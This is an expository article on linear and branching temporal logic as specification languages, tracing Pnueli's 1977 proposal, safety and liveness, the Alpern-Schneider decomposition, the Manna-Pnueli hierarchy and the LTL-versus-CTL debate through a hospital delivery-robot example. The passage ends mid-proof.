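# Linear and Branching Temporal Logic as Languages for Specifying the Behavior of AI Systems

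## Temporal formulas and Pnueli's proposal of 1977

Temporal logic is a branch of logic for statements whose truth changes over time. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary propositional logic, so a short formula can express that no one enters before getting permission, or that every request is later answered. Computer scientists use two main families. Formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL) are true or false of a single course of events, while branching-time logics such as computation tree logic (CTL) also quantify over the different futures open to a system at a given moment. Engineers use both to specify what a system must do, so that a person or a program can check whether it does. They were first applied to computer programs and circuits, then to spacecraft and robots. More recently, researchers have written temporal formulas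 for neural networks that control machines and for software agents built on language models.

### Programs that never halt

In the mid-1970s, the usual way to define a correct program was to relate its output to its input. A correct sorting program, for example, takes a list of numbers and halts with the same numbers in order. The main proof technique, as Apt and Zuck (2010) recall in their *Obituary* of Amir Pnueli, was Tony Hoare's method of assertions, which other researchers had just extended to parallel programs. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) pointed out that this tradition left out programs for which halting is "rather an abnormal situation". An operating system, for example, computes no final result and is correct if it keeps responding to requests for as long as it runs.

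For such programs, Pnueli singled out two kinds of requirement, invariances and eventualities. An invariance is a condition that holds in every state of every execution, for instance that two processes never use the same printer at once. An eventuality requires that whenever p becomes true, q is true then or at some later time. The older notion of correctness, that a program started on a proper input reaches its exit with the right output, is a special case of an eventuality.

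One could write these requirements with explicit clock variables ("for every time t₁ at which p holds there is a time t₂ ≥ t₁ at which q holds"), as Pnueli had done with Nissim Francez a year earlier. He now thought this notation too powerful, since it could express any dependence on time and so hid which features of time the proofs needed. He turned instead to the "tense logic" that the philosopher Arthur Prior had devised in the 1950s to clarify old arguments about free will and divine foreknowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999), it had four operators: F ("it will be the case"), G ("it is always going to be the case") and their counterparts for the past. Prior's formulas have no clock variables; each is true or false at an implicit "now". Pnueli kept only F and G, and wrote his eventuality as G(p → F q).

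Pnueli also asked whether programs need a logic of time. He concluded that deterministic, sequential, well-structured programs do not, because the current line and the values of the loop counters determine how far execution has got. When a program cycles forever or several processes interleave their steps, execution can return to the same line repeatedly, so the position in the program no longer determines the point in time.

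### Runs and traces

Pnueli modeled a system as a set of states, an initial state, and a relation that links each state to its possible successors. He remarked that this general model covers programs that manipulate physical objects, such as robot-driving programs, provided that the system changes in discrete steps. A *run* is one execution, an infinite sequence of states that starts in the initial state and follows the relation from each state to the next. Because a state can have several successors, a system usually has many runs.

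A state may include every variable in memory and every joint angle, but a formula needs only a little of this information. The specifier therefore picks a set of *atomic propositions*, basic statements such as "the robot is at its dock" that are true or false in each state. The *labelling function* maps each state to the set of atomic propositions true in it. Applying it to every state of a run gives a *trace*, an infinite sequence of sets σ = σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, … . LTL formulas are about traces, so two runs with the same trace satisfy exactly the same formulas, even if they differ in other ways.

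Some runs end. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) make a finite run infinite by repeating its last state forever or by adding endless dummy events. This lets one theory cover both finite and infinite runs, but whether a formula holds can then depend on where the run happened to stop. Logicians later defined a separate semantics for finite traces.

### The operators

In LTL, every atomic proposition is a formula, and if φ and ψ are formulas, then so are ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ, X φ and φ U ψ. The remaining operators are abbreviations. F φ stands for true U φ, G φ for ¬F¬φ, and φ W ψ for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. The definitions below state when each formula is true at position i of a trace. The last three rows define past operators, which are an optional extension.

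| Formula | Reading | True at position i when |
|---|---|---|
| p | atomic proposition | p belongs to σᵢ |
| X φ | next | φ is true at i + 1 |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at some j ≥ i |
| G φ | always | φ is true at every j ≥ i |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some j ≥ i, and φ at every k with i ≤ k < j |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ is true at i, or φ is true at every j ≥ i |
| Y φ | yesterday | i > 0 and φ is true at i − 1 |
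| O φ | once | φ is true at some j ≤ i |
| φ S ψ | since | ψ is true at some j ≤ i, and φ at every k with j < k ≤ i |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0, and a system satisfies a formula if all its traces do. A system can therefore fail to satisfy both a formula and its negation. If a robot receives a call in some traces and none in others, it satisfies neither F call nor ¬F call.

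Two details of the table confuse newcomers. First, the present counts as part of the future, so F φ is true now if φ is true now. Pnueli chose this reading in 1977 and computer scientists have mostly kept it, whereas philosophers tend to use a strict version in which F covers only later moments. Second, U requires its second argument to be true now or later, while W does not.

The 1977 paper had neither U nor X. The philosopher Hans Kamp had introduced "until" and "since" in his 1968 dissertation, and they entered the logic of programs a few years after Pnueli's proposal. Pnueli's paper mentions a fairness requirement on an operating system that shows why "until" is useful. If user A asks for a resource and user B asks for it later, B must not get it before A. He counted four time variables in this requirement and set it aside. With "until", its core can be written in a few symbols: from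 A's request onwards, ¬grantB U grantA.

### The delivery robot

For example, five atomic propositions describe a robot that carries medicines around a hospital: *call* (someone has just requested a delivery), *deliver* (the robot is handing over a delivery), *dock* (it is at its charging dock), *ward* (it is inside a closed ward) and *permit* (staff have given it access). The robot's designers want three things.

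- ¬ward W permit: the robot does not enter the ward before it has permission.
- G(call → F deliver): every call is eventually followed by a delivery.
- GF dock: the robot returns to its dock again and again. At every position (G) there is still a visit to the dock to come (F), which amounts to infinitely many visits.

In one run, the robot waits at the dock, receives a call, obtains permission, enters the ward, delivers, and returns to the dock, where it stays forever.

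| Position | True propositions | F deliver | call → F deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dock | true | true |
| 1 | dock, call | true | true |
| 2 | permit | true | true |
| 3 | ward | true | true |
| 4 | ward, deliver | true | true |
| 5, 6, 7, … | dock | false | true |

Evaluation of ¬ward W permit starts at position 0 and moves right. At positions 0 and 1, permit is false, so ¬ward must be true, and it is. At position 2, permit is true, so the formula is true whatever happens from position 3 on. If the robot had entered the ward at position 2 and obtained permission only at position 3, the evaluation would have failed at position 2, and nothing later in the run could have made the formula true.

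G(call → F deliver) is easier to evaluate from the inside out. F deliver is true at positions 0 to 4, since the delivery at position 4 lies at or after each of them, and false from position 5 on. The implication is true at position 1 because both its sides are true, and everywhere else because there is no call, so the whole formula is true. Now add a second call at position 7 that is never followed by a delivery. The implication becomes false at position 7, which makes the G-formula false at positions 0 to 7. An observer who had watched only the first thousand steps could not have known this, because a delivery might still have come at step 1,001. The permission requirement, as above, can be permanently violated at a definite step, and this difference between the two formulas underlies the distinction between safety and liveness properties.

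The formulas are exact, but they may not express what the designers intended. A single delivery after ten calls satisfies G(call → F deliver) for all ten. The formula also sets no deadline; Pnueli noted that whether a response takes ten milliseconds or ten seconds is a quantitative question outside the two kinds of requirement he treated. The formula ¬ward W permit constrains the robot only until the first permission, after which it may enter and leave the ward freely. Requiring a new permission for each visit means adding a formula such as G((ward ∧ X ¬ward) → X(¬ward W permit)), which keeps the robot out of the ward after each visit until it has permission again.

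The choice of W over U matters here too, because ¬ward U permit would fail in any run in which staff never gave permission, although the robot had done nothing wrong. Even with W, if a call comes from inside the ward and permission never arrives, the robot cannot deliver, as the second requirement demands, without breaking the first. Dropping the second requirement would not help, because a robot that never leaves its dock satisfies the other two. Manna and Pnueli call this kind of gap underspecification, and regard it as the constant risk of any specification that consists of a list of properties.

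With the past operators, the permission requirement becomes G(ward → O permit), which some readers find more natural. It means "whenever the robot is in the ward, permission has been given at some point", and at position 0 it is equivalent to ¬ward W permit. Vardi's *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic* gives an example of the same form, in which a message can arrive only if someone has sent it.

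### From formula to automaton

The standard procedure for checking a formula by machine turns the formula into an automaton, a device with finitely many states that reads a trace one set at a time and changes state according to what it reads. For infinite traces, the usual kind is the Büchi automaton, which the logician Julius Richard Büchi introduced in the early 1960s. Some of its states are accepting, and it accepts a trace if it can visit accepting states infinitely often while reading that trace.

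An automaton for GF dock needs only two states, *home* and *away*, and starts in *away*. It goes to *home* whenever it reads a set that contains dock, and to *away* whenever it reads any other set. Only *home* is accepting. On the trace in the table, the automaton passes through *home*, *home*, *away*, *away*, *away*, and then stays in *home* forever, so it accepts. If the robot had broken down in a corridor after position 4, the automaton would have stayed in *away*, and the two early visits to *home* would not have been enough for it to accept.

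An ordinary finite automaton is enough for a finite trace, and whether it accepts depends on the state it ends in. For example, an automaton that checks ¬ward W permit on a completed delivery round starts in *waiting*. From there, it moves to *permitted* if it reads a set containing permit, and to *violated* if it reads a set containing ward but not permit; otherwise it stays in *waiting*. Once it enters *permitted* or *violated*, it remains there. It accepts if it ends in *waiting* or *permitted*.

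Pnueli's paper already contained a version of this idea. He showed that one can decide whether a formula holds for a system with finitely many states, and he gave a direct method for G(p → F q). For the robot, the method uses a graph whose nodes are the robot's states and whose edges are its possible steps. It deletes every node in which deliver is true, then searches for an infinite path from each remaining node in which call is true. Because the graph is finite, any such path must eventually go round a cycle, and it describes a run in which a call is never answered. If there is no such path, the formula holds. Pnueli counted only fair paths, on which every process gets its turn infinitely often, because otherwise a scheduler that ignored one process for ever would make almost every eventuality fail. For formulas in general, he sketched in an appendix how to construct, piece by piece, the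 set of traces that satisfy a formula, and then how to test whether all the system's runs belong to it.

Vardi's *From Church and Prior to PSL* traces the modern method through the following decade. To check GF dock, one builds an automaton for its negation, ¬GF dock, combines it with the model of the robot, and searches the combination for a reachable cycle that passes through an accepting state. Any such cycle yields a run that violates the requirement. The translation is the main difficulty, since a formula of length n can require an automaton with a number of states exponential in n. This is usually defended on the grounds that people write short formulas, while the running time grows only linearly with the number of states in the system model, which may have millions.

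Engineers and researchers use formulas in four main ways. In *model checking*, an algorithm searches all the runs of a model of the system for one that violates the formula. In *reactive synthesis*, an algorithm constructs a controller from the formula alone that satisfies it whatever the environment does, or reports that none exists. (Vardi notes that the logician Alonzo Church posed both problems for circuits in 1957, twenty years before Pnueli's paper.) In *monitoring*, a program follows a single run as it happens and raises an alarm once the steps so far make a violation certain. In *reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, the designer derives the rewards from the formula, often using its automaton, so that the agent earns the most reward by satisfying the formula.

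## Safety and liveness, 1977 to 1990

Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), published a few months before Pnueli's paper, divided the correctness properties of concurrent programs in nearly the same way. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something must happen. In Lamport's main example of safety, one process puts messages into a fixed-size buffer and another takes them out. The first must never add a message to a full buffer, nor the second take one from an empty buffer. His example of liveness was termination.

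In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) traced the division between safety and liveness to Robert Floyd's 1967 work on single-process programs. Floyd had separately proved that a program can halt only with the right answer and that it does halt. Few of Lamport's algorithms were supposed to halt, so he needed a more general version of each property. He borrowed the names from Petri nets, a graphical notation for concurrent processes, where they have other meanings.

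Safety is broader than Pnueli's invariance. An invariance constrains each state on its own, but ¬ward W permit cannot be checked one state at a time, because the robot's being in the ward does not determine whether it had permission earlier. Lamport observed that extra variables allow such properties to be expressed as invariances. The robot example needs only one variable, *permitted*, which is false until the first position where permit is true, and true from then on. Then ¬ward W permit holds exactly when the invariance G(ward → permitted) does.

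To prove the safety property G(ward → permitted), it is enough to show that the implication is true at the start and that no single step of the robot can make it false. A liveness proof usually finds a quantity that cannot fall forever, such as the number of corridor segments between the robot and the patient, and shows that it keeps falling until the delivery happens. Model checkers also treat the two kinds of property separately. *Safety and Liveness on Finite Words* (Geatti, Pessotto and Tonetta, 2025) mentions the algorithms IC3 for safety and K-Liveness for liveness.

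### Definitions through prefixes

"Something will not happen" is too loose a definition of safety to classify formulas, because G(call → F deliver) also states that something will not happen, namely that a call goes unanswered forever. Lamport gave a rigorous definition of safety in 1984. Alpern and Schneider (1985) rigorously defined liveness in *Defining Liveness* and gave a slightly more general definition of safety. They define a property as a set of infinite sequences, so a formula expresses the set of traces that satisfy it. A *prefix* α of a trace is its first n positions, for some finite n, and a *continuation* β is an infinite sequence appended to a prefix to form the trace αβ.

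- P is a *safety property* if every trace outside P has a finite prefix α such that αβ is outside P for every continuation β. Such an α is a *bad prefix*.
- P is a *liveness property* if every finite prefix α has some continuation β such that αβ is in P.

If the robot enters the ward at position 2 and nobody has given permission by then, positions 0 to 2 form a bad prefix for ¬ward W permit. G(call → F deliver) has no bad prefixes, because any finite prefix can be continued with a delivery at the next step, which answers all the pending calls, and no further calls after that.

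A finite prefix is a *good prefix* for a property P if every continuation of it gives a trace in P. P is a *guarantee property*, or co-safety property, if every trace in P has a good prefix. F deliver is a guarantee property because any prefix that contains a delivery is good. A property is a guarantee property exactly when its negation is a safety property.

Under Alpern and Schneider's definition, the bad thing in a safety property must be discrete, meaning that if it happens, it happens at an identifiable point. The good thing in a liveness property need not be discrete. In GF dock, for example, it consists of infinitely many visits to the dock, so it is not complete at any point.

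They also defended the definition of liveness against looser and stricter alternatives. A looser definition, they argued, would admit properties for which some prefix α has no satisfying continuation. But then α is a bad thing that the property forbids, so the property is partly a safety property. Stricter definitions exclude properties that ought to count. A. P. Sistla had proposed *absolute liveness*, which requires that adding any finite prefix to the front of a satisfying trace produces another satisfying trace. G(call → F deliver) fails this test. The trace in which nothing ever happens satisfies it, but the same trace preceded by a prefix that ends in a call does not.

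Alpern and Schneider also considered *uniform liveness*, which requires a single continuation that works after every prefix. Their counterexample, adapted to the hospital robot, is "if the robot starts at its dock, it eventually stays there for good; otherwise it eventually stays away for good". Each case requires something to happen eventually, but no single continuation satisfies both. They did not claim to have proved their own definition correct, because "good thing" had no earlier definition to compare it with.

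The set of all traces is the only property that is both a safety and a liveness property, because a liveness property has no bad prefixes and a safety property that excludes any trace has at least one. The conjunction of two safety properties is always a safety property, but the conjunction of two liveness properties may not be a liveness property. For example, "the robot eventually stays at its dock for good" and "the robot eventually stays away from its dock for good" are both liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both. The computer scientist Gordon Plotkin disliked the definition of liveness for this reason.

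Plotkin also supplied the topological interpretation that Alpern and Schneider used. Two traces are close if they agree for a long time before they first differ. The safety properties are then the closed sets, which contain the limit of every converging sequence of their members, and the liveness properties are the dense sets, which have members arbitrarily close to any trace. The formula ¬ward U permit expresses neither kind of property. Traces in which the robot waits outside the ward and permission arrives at position 1, 2, 3, and so on all satisfy the formula. They converge to a trace in which the robot waits forever without permission, which violates the formula, so the set of satisfying traces is not closed. It is not dense either, because if the robot enters the ward without permission at position 0, every trace that starts the same way also violates the formula.

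### The decomposition theorem

Many requirements, such as ¬ward U permit, are neither safety nor liveness properties. But Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the result can be proved using only finite prefixes.

For any property P, let S be the set of traces whose finite prefixes can each be extended to a trace in P. Let L be the set of traces that are in P or outside S.

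1. S is a safety property. A trace outside S has a prefix α with no continuation in P. Every other trace that begins with α is outside S for the same reason, so α is a bad prefix for S.
2. L is a liveness property. Take any finite prefix α. If α has a continuation in P, the resulting trace is in P and therefore in L. If it has none, every trace that begins with α is outside S and therefore in L.
3. The intersection of S and L is P. A trace in P is in L by construction, and it is in S because each of its prefixes has a continuation in P, namely the rest of the trace. Conversely, a trace in both S and L is not outside S, so it can be in L only because it is in P.

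S is the closure of P in the topological sense, and it is the smallest safety property that contains P.

For ¬ward U permit, a prefix can be extended to a satisfying trace as long as the robot has not entered the ward before permission, because permission has either already arrived or may still arrive. S is therefore ¬ward W permit. The only traces in S that violate the original formula are those in which the robot stays out of the ward and permission never arrives. L must exclude exactly those traces, so it is F(ward ∨ permit).

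Most people would write F permit instead. This stronger liveness property also works, because (¬ward W permit) ∧ F permit is equivalent to ¬ward U permit. So the liveness part is not unique, and the proof constructs the weakest one that fits S. Using F permit has the practical advantage of separating responsibilities, because the robot can ensure ¬ward W permit by itself, while F permit depends on the staff.

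Manolios and Trefler recount that Alpern and Schneider also showed, in a later paper, how to split a Büchi automaton into one for the safety part and one for the liveness part. For the safety part, one deletes the states from which the automaton can no longer accept and makes all the others accepting. For example, an automaton for ¬ward U permit has the states *waiting*, *permitted* and *violated*, of which only *permitted* is accepting. Deleting *violated* and making *waiting* accepting produces an automaton for ¬ward W permit.

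The theorem covers all sets of traces, including those that no LTL formula expresses, so it does not guarantee that the safety and liveness parts of an LTL property can be expressed in LTL. Alpern and Schneider noted that it would be enough to show this for the safety part, and Maretić, Dashti and Basin did so in 2014. One reason the result is plausible is that the safety part can be written as G π if there is a past formula π that is true at a position exactly when the prefix up to that position can still be extended to satisfy the property. For ¬ward U permit, π is ¬O(ward ∧ ¬O permit), "the robot has never been in the ward without permission at that time or before", and G π simplifies to G(ward → O permit).

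Replacing U by W produced the safety part in this example, but it does not always do so. Eisner, Fisman and Havlicek showed in *Safety and liveness, weakness and strength, and the underlying topological relations* that the weak version of a formula can differ from its safety part when the specification contradicts itself. Suppose a specification combines ¬ward U permit with G ¬permit. No trace satisfies both, so no prefix has a satisfying continuation and the safety part is false from the start. With W in place of U, a robot that stays outside forever without a permit satisfies both, so the weak version does not reveal the contradiction.

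Safety and liveness parts that are written separately can contradict each other. *Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure*, a thread on the mailing list for Lamport's specification language TLA+, gives an example. The safety part lets a variable x start at 1 or 2 and change only by doubling, and the liveness part requires x to equal 17 eventually. Each part is satisfiable alone, but no system can satisfy both. Specifiers call a pair *machine-closed* if every prefix that the safety part allows has a continuation that satisfies both parts. The S and L of the theorem always form such a pair.

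Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided that there are at least two states. For example, ¬ward W permit is the conjunction of (¬ward W permit) ∨ FG dock and (¬ward W permit) ∨ FG ¬dock. Each disjunction is a liveness property, since a robot that has broken the rule can still satisfy it by eventually staying at the dock for good, or by eventually staying away for good. The robot cannot do both, so the conjunction is equivalent to the original rule, which is a safety property. Classifying a list of requirements one at a time can therefore miss a bad prefix that exists only for the whole list.

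### The hierarchy of 1990

F deliver, GF dock and FG ¬ward are all liveness properties, but one delivery is enough to satisfy F deliver, while no finite number of visits to the dock satisfies GF dock. Manna and Pnueli (1990) described a finer classification, introduced by Orna Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Lenore Zuck in 1985. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, restate it in terms of prefixes. Given a test that every finite prefix either passes or fails, such as "the last position is at the dock", four of the six classes differ only in how many prefixes of a trace must pass, and the other two are combinations. The paper builds a new logic on this classification, using finite-trace formulas to describe the prefixes.

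| Class | Prefixes that must pass | Robot requirement | Formula | What a finite run can settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | all | The robot does not enter the ward before it has permission. | ¬ward W permit | violation; also satisfaction, once permission comes in time |
| Guarantee | at least one | The robot makes a delivery. | F deliver | satisfaction |
| Obligation | "and"/"or" combinations of safety and guarantee | If the robot ever enters the ward, it makes a delivery at some time. | F ward → F deliver | satisfaction |
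| Recurrence | infinitely many | The robot returns to its dock again and again. | GF dock | nothing |
| Persistence | all but finitely many | From some point on, the robot stays out of the ward. | FG ¬ward | nothing |
| Reactivity | "and"/"or" combinations of recurrence and persistence | If calls keep coming, the robot keeps returning to its dock. | GF call → GF dock | nothing |

The obligation in the table, F ward → F deliver, is equivalent to G ¬ward ∨ F deliver, the disjunction of a safety property and a guarantee. Negation turns safety properties into guarantees and recurrence properties into persistence properties, and vice versa.

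The classes lower in the table contain the simpler ones. A safety property requires every prefix to pass some test. This is equivalent to requiring infinitely many prefixes to pass the new test "this prefix and all shorter ones pass the old test", so every safety property is also a recurrence property. For a guarantee property, the new test is "this prefix or some shorter one passes the old test". The same two new tests show that safety and guarantee properties are also persistence properties.

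A formula's syntax does not always show which class it belongs to. G(call → F deliver) begins with G but is a recurrence property, because it holds exactly when infinitely many prefixes have no pending call, meaning that a delivery has come at or after every call so far. If infinitely many prefixes pass this test, every call has its delivery. If only finitely many pass, some call is always pending after a certain point. Since a single delivery answers all pending calls, no delivery can come after that point, and the pending call is never answered.

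A guarantee property in the hierarchy may or may not be a liveness property. The formula ¬ward U permit expresses a guarantee, because any prefix that ends with timely permission is enough to satisfy it, but it is not a liveness property. The formula F permit expresses a property that is both. "Something good happens" describes guarantees fairly well, so it is a misleading slogan for liveness.

The reactivity requirement has the form of a *fairness condition*. Such conditions exclude runs in which a scheduler or an environment neglects a process forever, like the runs that Pnueli left out when he counted only fair paths. If p stands for "this process is ready to run" and q for "this process runs", then GF p → GF q is *strong fairness*: a process that is ready infinitely often also runs infinitely often. *Weak fairness*, FG p → GF q, guarantees this only for a process that stays ready without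 interruption from some point on. It is simpler because it is equivalent to GF(¬p ∨ q), a recurrence property. Strong fairness is not equivalent to any recurrence property and belongs only to the top class.

Designers mostly use fairness as an assumption. The robot cannot satisfy G(call → F deliver) if the lift never comes, so they prove that it satisfies the formula in every run in which the lift comes infinitely often. Such an assumption helps only with liveness. It rules out no finite prefix of a run, so it cannot rule out a prefix that violates a safety property. Lamport had already noted in 1977 that proving liveness requires excluding executions that always favor the same process, but that excluding them makes no difference to safety.

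Manna and Pnueli's top class contains everything that LTL can express. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) also gives the classes a syntactic form. When negation appears only in front of atomic propositions, formulas built with "and", "or", X, F and U express guarantees, and formulas built with "and", "or", X, G and W express safety properties. One layer of X, F and U around safety formulas gives persistence, and one layer of X, G and W around guarantee formulas gives recurrence. Every LTL formula, however deeply its operators nest, is equivalent to an "and"/"or" combination of persistence and recurrence formulas.

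The first methods for finding that combination used automata and could produce a result astronomically longer than the original formula. In 2024, Esparza, Rubio and Sickert published rewriting rules that limit the growth to a single exponential. This matters for reactive synthesis, which needs a deterministic automaton, one with exactly one next state for each input. Making an automaton for a whole formula deterministic is hard, but the parts of the normal form have simple deterministic automata that can be combined. According to Weinhuber and colleagues, this is why the best-performing LTL synthesis tools, Strix and SemML, use the normal form.

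The restricted syntax also gives specifiers an easy way to ensure that a formula expresses a safety property. As Geatti and colleagues note, every safety property that LTL can express has a formula in the safety fragment. Nobody has found a comparable fragment for liveness. Orna Kupferman and Vardi showed that deciding whether an LTL formula expresses a liveness property takes memory exponential in the formula's length in the worst case, while polynomial memory is enough to decide whether it expresses a safety property.

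### Idle robots, endless waiting and deadlines

A robot that never leaves its dock breaks no rule that only forbids actions, so such rules alone do not specify a useful robot. Training a robot with these rules alone, or using them to block its unsafe actions, does not require it to move. The natural remedy is to add a liveness requirement such as G(call → F deliver), which a robot that stays docked forever violates if it is ever called.

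Liveness requirements have no bad prefixes, so no test or field trial of a robot, however long, can refute one. Monitors and learning algorithms have the same limitation because they see only finitely many steps.

A model checker can refute a liveness requirement by searching a model of the system for a cycle that the robot can follow forever without delivering. The result is only as reliable as the model, and an accurate model with finitely many states may not be available for a robot whose behavior comes from a large neural network.

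Setting a deadline changes the class of the requirement. "Every call is followed by a delivery within ten steps" is, in LTL,

G(call → (deliver ∨ X deliver ∨ XX deliver ∨ … ∨ X¹⁰ deliver)),

where X¹⁰ stands for ten X's in a row. It is a safety property. A call without a delivery at the same position or at any of the next ten forms a bad prefix, and an observer can announce the violation at that moment. The idle robot is now in breach of a safety requirement too, as soon as a call has gone unanswered for ten steps.

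This works because an infinite trace always continues past the deadline. It fails if a run can end before then. Geatti and colleagues define safety for sets of finite traces in the same way, through bad prefixes, and prove that the safety properties are exactly the sets that contain every prefix of each of their traces. If such a requirement allows a completed delivery round, it also allows the robot to stop for good halfway along the corridor, or before the first step. A safety requirement on finite runs therefore cannot make a robot act.

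Deadlines have drawbacks even where they work, because somebody has to choose the time limit. Without a deadline, a robot can satisfy the specification by answering the first call after an hour, the second after two hours and the hundredth after a hundred hours. A ten-minute deadline rules this out, but a robot that arrives after eleven minutes because the lift was full also violates it. One late arrival makes the formula false for the whole trace, whatever the robot does afterwards, so the formula no longer distinguishes a robot that recovers from one that gives up.

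The number also depends on the length of a step. If the robot's software records ten positions per second, ten minutes are 6,000 positions, and the formula needs up to 6,000 nested X's. An automaton that checks the formula has to count how long the oldest pending call has waited, which takes about 6,000 states.

A finite model sometimes implies a bound on waiting time. If a model with n states satisfies G(call → F deliver) on all its runs, without any fairness assumption, then a delivery always comes within n steps of a call. A longer wait would take the robot through the same state twice without a delivery, and it could repeat that loop forever, which would violate the formula. For a model with millions of states, the bound is usually too large to be useful. With a fairness assumption, the argument fails, because the assumption may exclude the endless loop while still allowing the robot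 to go round it any finite number of times.

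## Linear time and branching time, 1980 to 2009

All the classes in the 1990 hierarchy contain conditions on single traces. Some requirements concern the choices open to a system. For example, a hospital may want its robot to be able to return to its dock at any time, even on a day when it has no reason to go there. A trace cannot show whether the robot meets this requirement, because it records only what the robot did, not what else it could have done.

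The logician Saul Kripke, then a high-school student in Omaha, described a branching model of time in a September 1958 letter to Arthur Prior, which Vardi quotes in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*. Kripke wrote that if the future is not determined, the present moment has several possible next moments, and each of these has several of its own. The moments therefore form a tree, and each branch is one possible course of events. Prior built logics on this idea, but they lacked operators for "on every future" and "on some future", which computer scientists added around 1980.

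### Two meanings of "sometime"

The dispute in computer science began with Lamport's *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"* (1980). In a later note on the paper, Lamport recalls a seminar on Pnueli's logic that Susan Owicki organized at Stanford around 1978, where people kept getting confused about "always" and "eventually". In that logic, "it doesn't always rain" means that the rain stops at some point, but computer scientists who say that a program doesn't always produce the right answer mean only that it might produce a wrong one.

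Lamport interpreted a single set of formulas, built with G and F, in two ways. In linear time, the formulas are about the one future that will actually occur. In branching time, they are about all possible futures, so F p is true now if p comes true in every one of them. "Not never p" (¬G¬p) is then weaker than "sometime p" (F p), because it requires p to come true in at least one possible future rather than all of them. In linear time, the two are equivalent. Lamport proved that no linear formula matched the branching "not never p" and no branching formula matched the linear FG p, so each interpretation could express something the other could not.

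He argued that the right choice depends on what the branches stand for. A nondeterministic algorithm, as automata theorists understand it, pursues all its possibilities at once and succeeds if one of them does, so its correctness depends on whether a successful path exists. In a model of a concurrent program, the branches stand for the orders in which the processes might take their steps. Only one of these orders will occur, and the program has to behave correctly in that one.

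Both interpretations could express the basic safety and liveness requirements, so Lamport's case for linear time rested on how people prove them. Liveness proofs often assume strong fairness, which his branching-time logic could not express. They also repeatedly use the argument that p must come true because the program would make it true if it stayed false. This argument relies on F p ∨ G¬p, which holds in any single future. Under the branching interpretation, the formula means that p comes true in all futures or in none, but in many systems p comes true in some futures and not in others.

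Lamport knew that a single logic could cover both interpretations, but he rejected the idea. He argued that a temporal logic is useful because it hides irrelevant details of the model, so a more expressive logic is not automatically better. He left out the operator X for the same reason.

### CTL and CTL*

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson published computation tree logic (CTL) in 1981. *Decision Procedures and Expressiveness in the Temporal Logic of Branching Time* (Emerson and Halpern, 1985) describes it as an earlier branching-time logic, UB, with "until" added. CTL uses two *path quantifiers*, A ("on all paths") and E ("on some path"), to specify which futures a formula is about.

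A *path* from a state s is an infinite sequence of states that starts at s and follows the system's transition relation, so a run is a path from the initial state. A CTL formula is true or false at a state. Every atomic proposition is a CTL formula, and if Φ and Ψ are CTL formulas, then so are ¬Φ, Φ ∧ Ψ, AX Φ, EX Φ, AF Φ, EF Φ, AG Φ, EG Φ, A[Φ U Ψ] and E[Φ U Ψ]. Each temporal operator has a path quantifier directly in front of it. The four combinations with F and G are the most common.

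| Formula | True at state s when | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| AG Φ | Φ is true in every state reachable from s | AG ¬ward: the robot cannot get into the ward |
| AF Φ | every path from s contains a state where Φ is true | AF dock: the robot will get to its dock, whichever path it takes |
| EF Φ | Φ is true in some state reachable from s | EF dock: the robot can still get to its dock |
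| EG Φ | some path from s has Φ true in all its states | EG ¬deliver: the robot can go on forever without delivering |

Emerson and Joseph Halpern answered Lamport in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited* (1986), which they had first presented in 1983. They defined a larger logic, CTL*, in which a path quantifier can stand in front of any linear-time formula. It has two kinds of formula:

- *State formulas* are atomic propositions, ¬Φ and Φ ∧ Ψ for state formulas Φ and Ψ, and Aφ and Eφ for any path formula φ.
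- *Path formulas* are all state formulas, together with ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ, X φ and φ U ψ for path formulas φ and ψ. F and G are abbreviations, as in LTL.

Aφ is true at a state if φ is true of every path from that state, and Eφ is true if φ is true of at least one. A state formula is true of a path if it is true at the path's first state. X and U mean the same as in LTL, with φ and ψ evaluated on the part of the path that starts at the relevant position. A system satisfies a state formula if the formula is true at the system's initial state.

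CTL is the part of CTL* in which every temporal operator has its own quantifier. An LTL formula φ corresponds to Aφ, whose only quantifier is the A at the front, because a system satisfies φ only if all its traces do.

Emerson and Halpern accepted that Lamport's theorems followed from his definitions, but objected that he had compared two particular logics and drawn a conclusion about linear and branching time logics in general. With the quantifiers written out, the proof step he wanted is A(F p ∨ G¬p), which is true in every state of every system. It differs from AF p ∨ AG¬p, the formula that fails in branching time. CTL* can also express strong fairness, as A(GF p → GF q).

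They also criticized his test for equivalence, which compared formulas only by whether they hold in all states of a model. The formula AF p ∧ ¬p ("p is false now but will come true") cannot hold in all states of any model, so it is equivalent to "false" under this test. Some sets of runs in his proofs could not have come from a system that moves from state to state by a fixed relation, so Emerson and Halpern proved the two incomparability theorems again for systems that do.

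They considered linear time generally adequate for verifying an existing program, since the verifier wants properties that hold on all paths and can prove them by reasoning about an arbitrary path. They recommended branching time for automatic checking and for specifications that require a program to have certain alternatives available.

### Neither logic contains the other

Many LTL formulas have an equivalent CTL formula. For example, G(call → F deliver) is equivalent to AG(call → AF deliver). *Automaton-Based Criteria for Membership in CTL* (Shaulian, 2017) quotes an estimate by Cindy Eisner and Dana Fisman that the "vast majority" of properties used in practice can be expressed in both logics.

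The formula AG EF dock, which means "from every reachable state the robot can still get to its dock", can be expressed in CTL but not in LTL. Mike Gordon proves this in his lecture slides with two small systems that also appear in Emerson and Halpern's proof. In the first system, the robot starts in a corridor. At each step it can stay there or move to the dock, where it then remains. In the second, the corridor is the only state, and the robot stays there forever.

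1. Suppose that some LTL formula φ is equivalent to AG EF dock.
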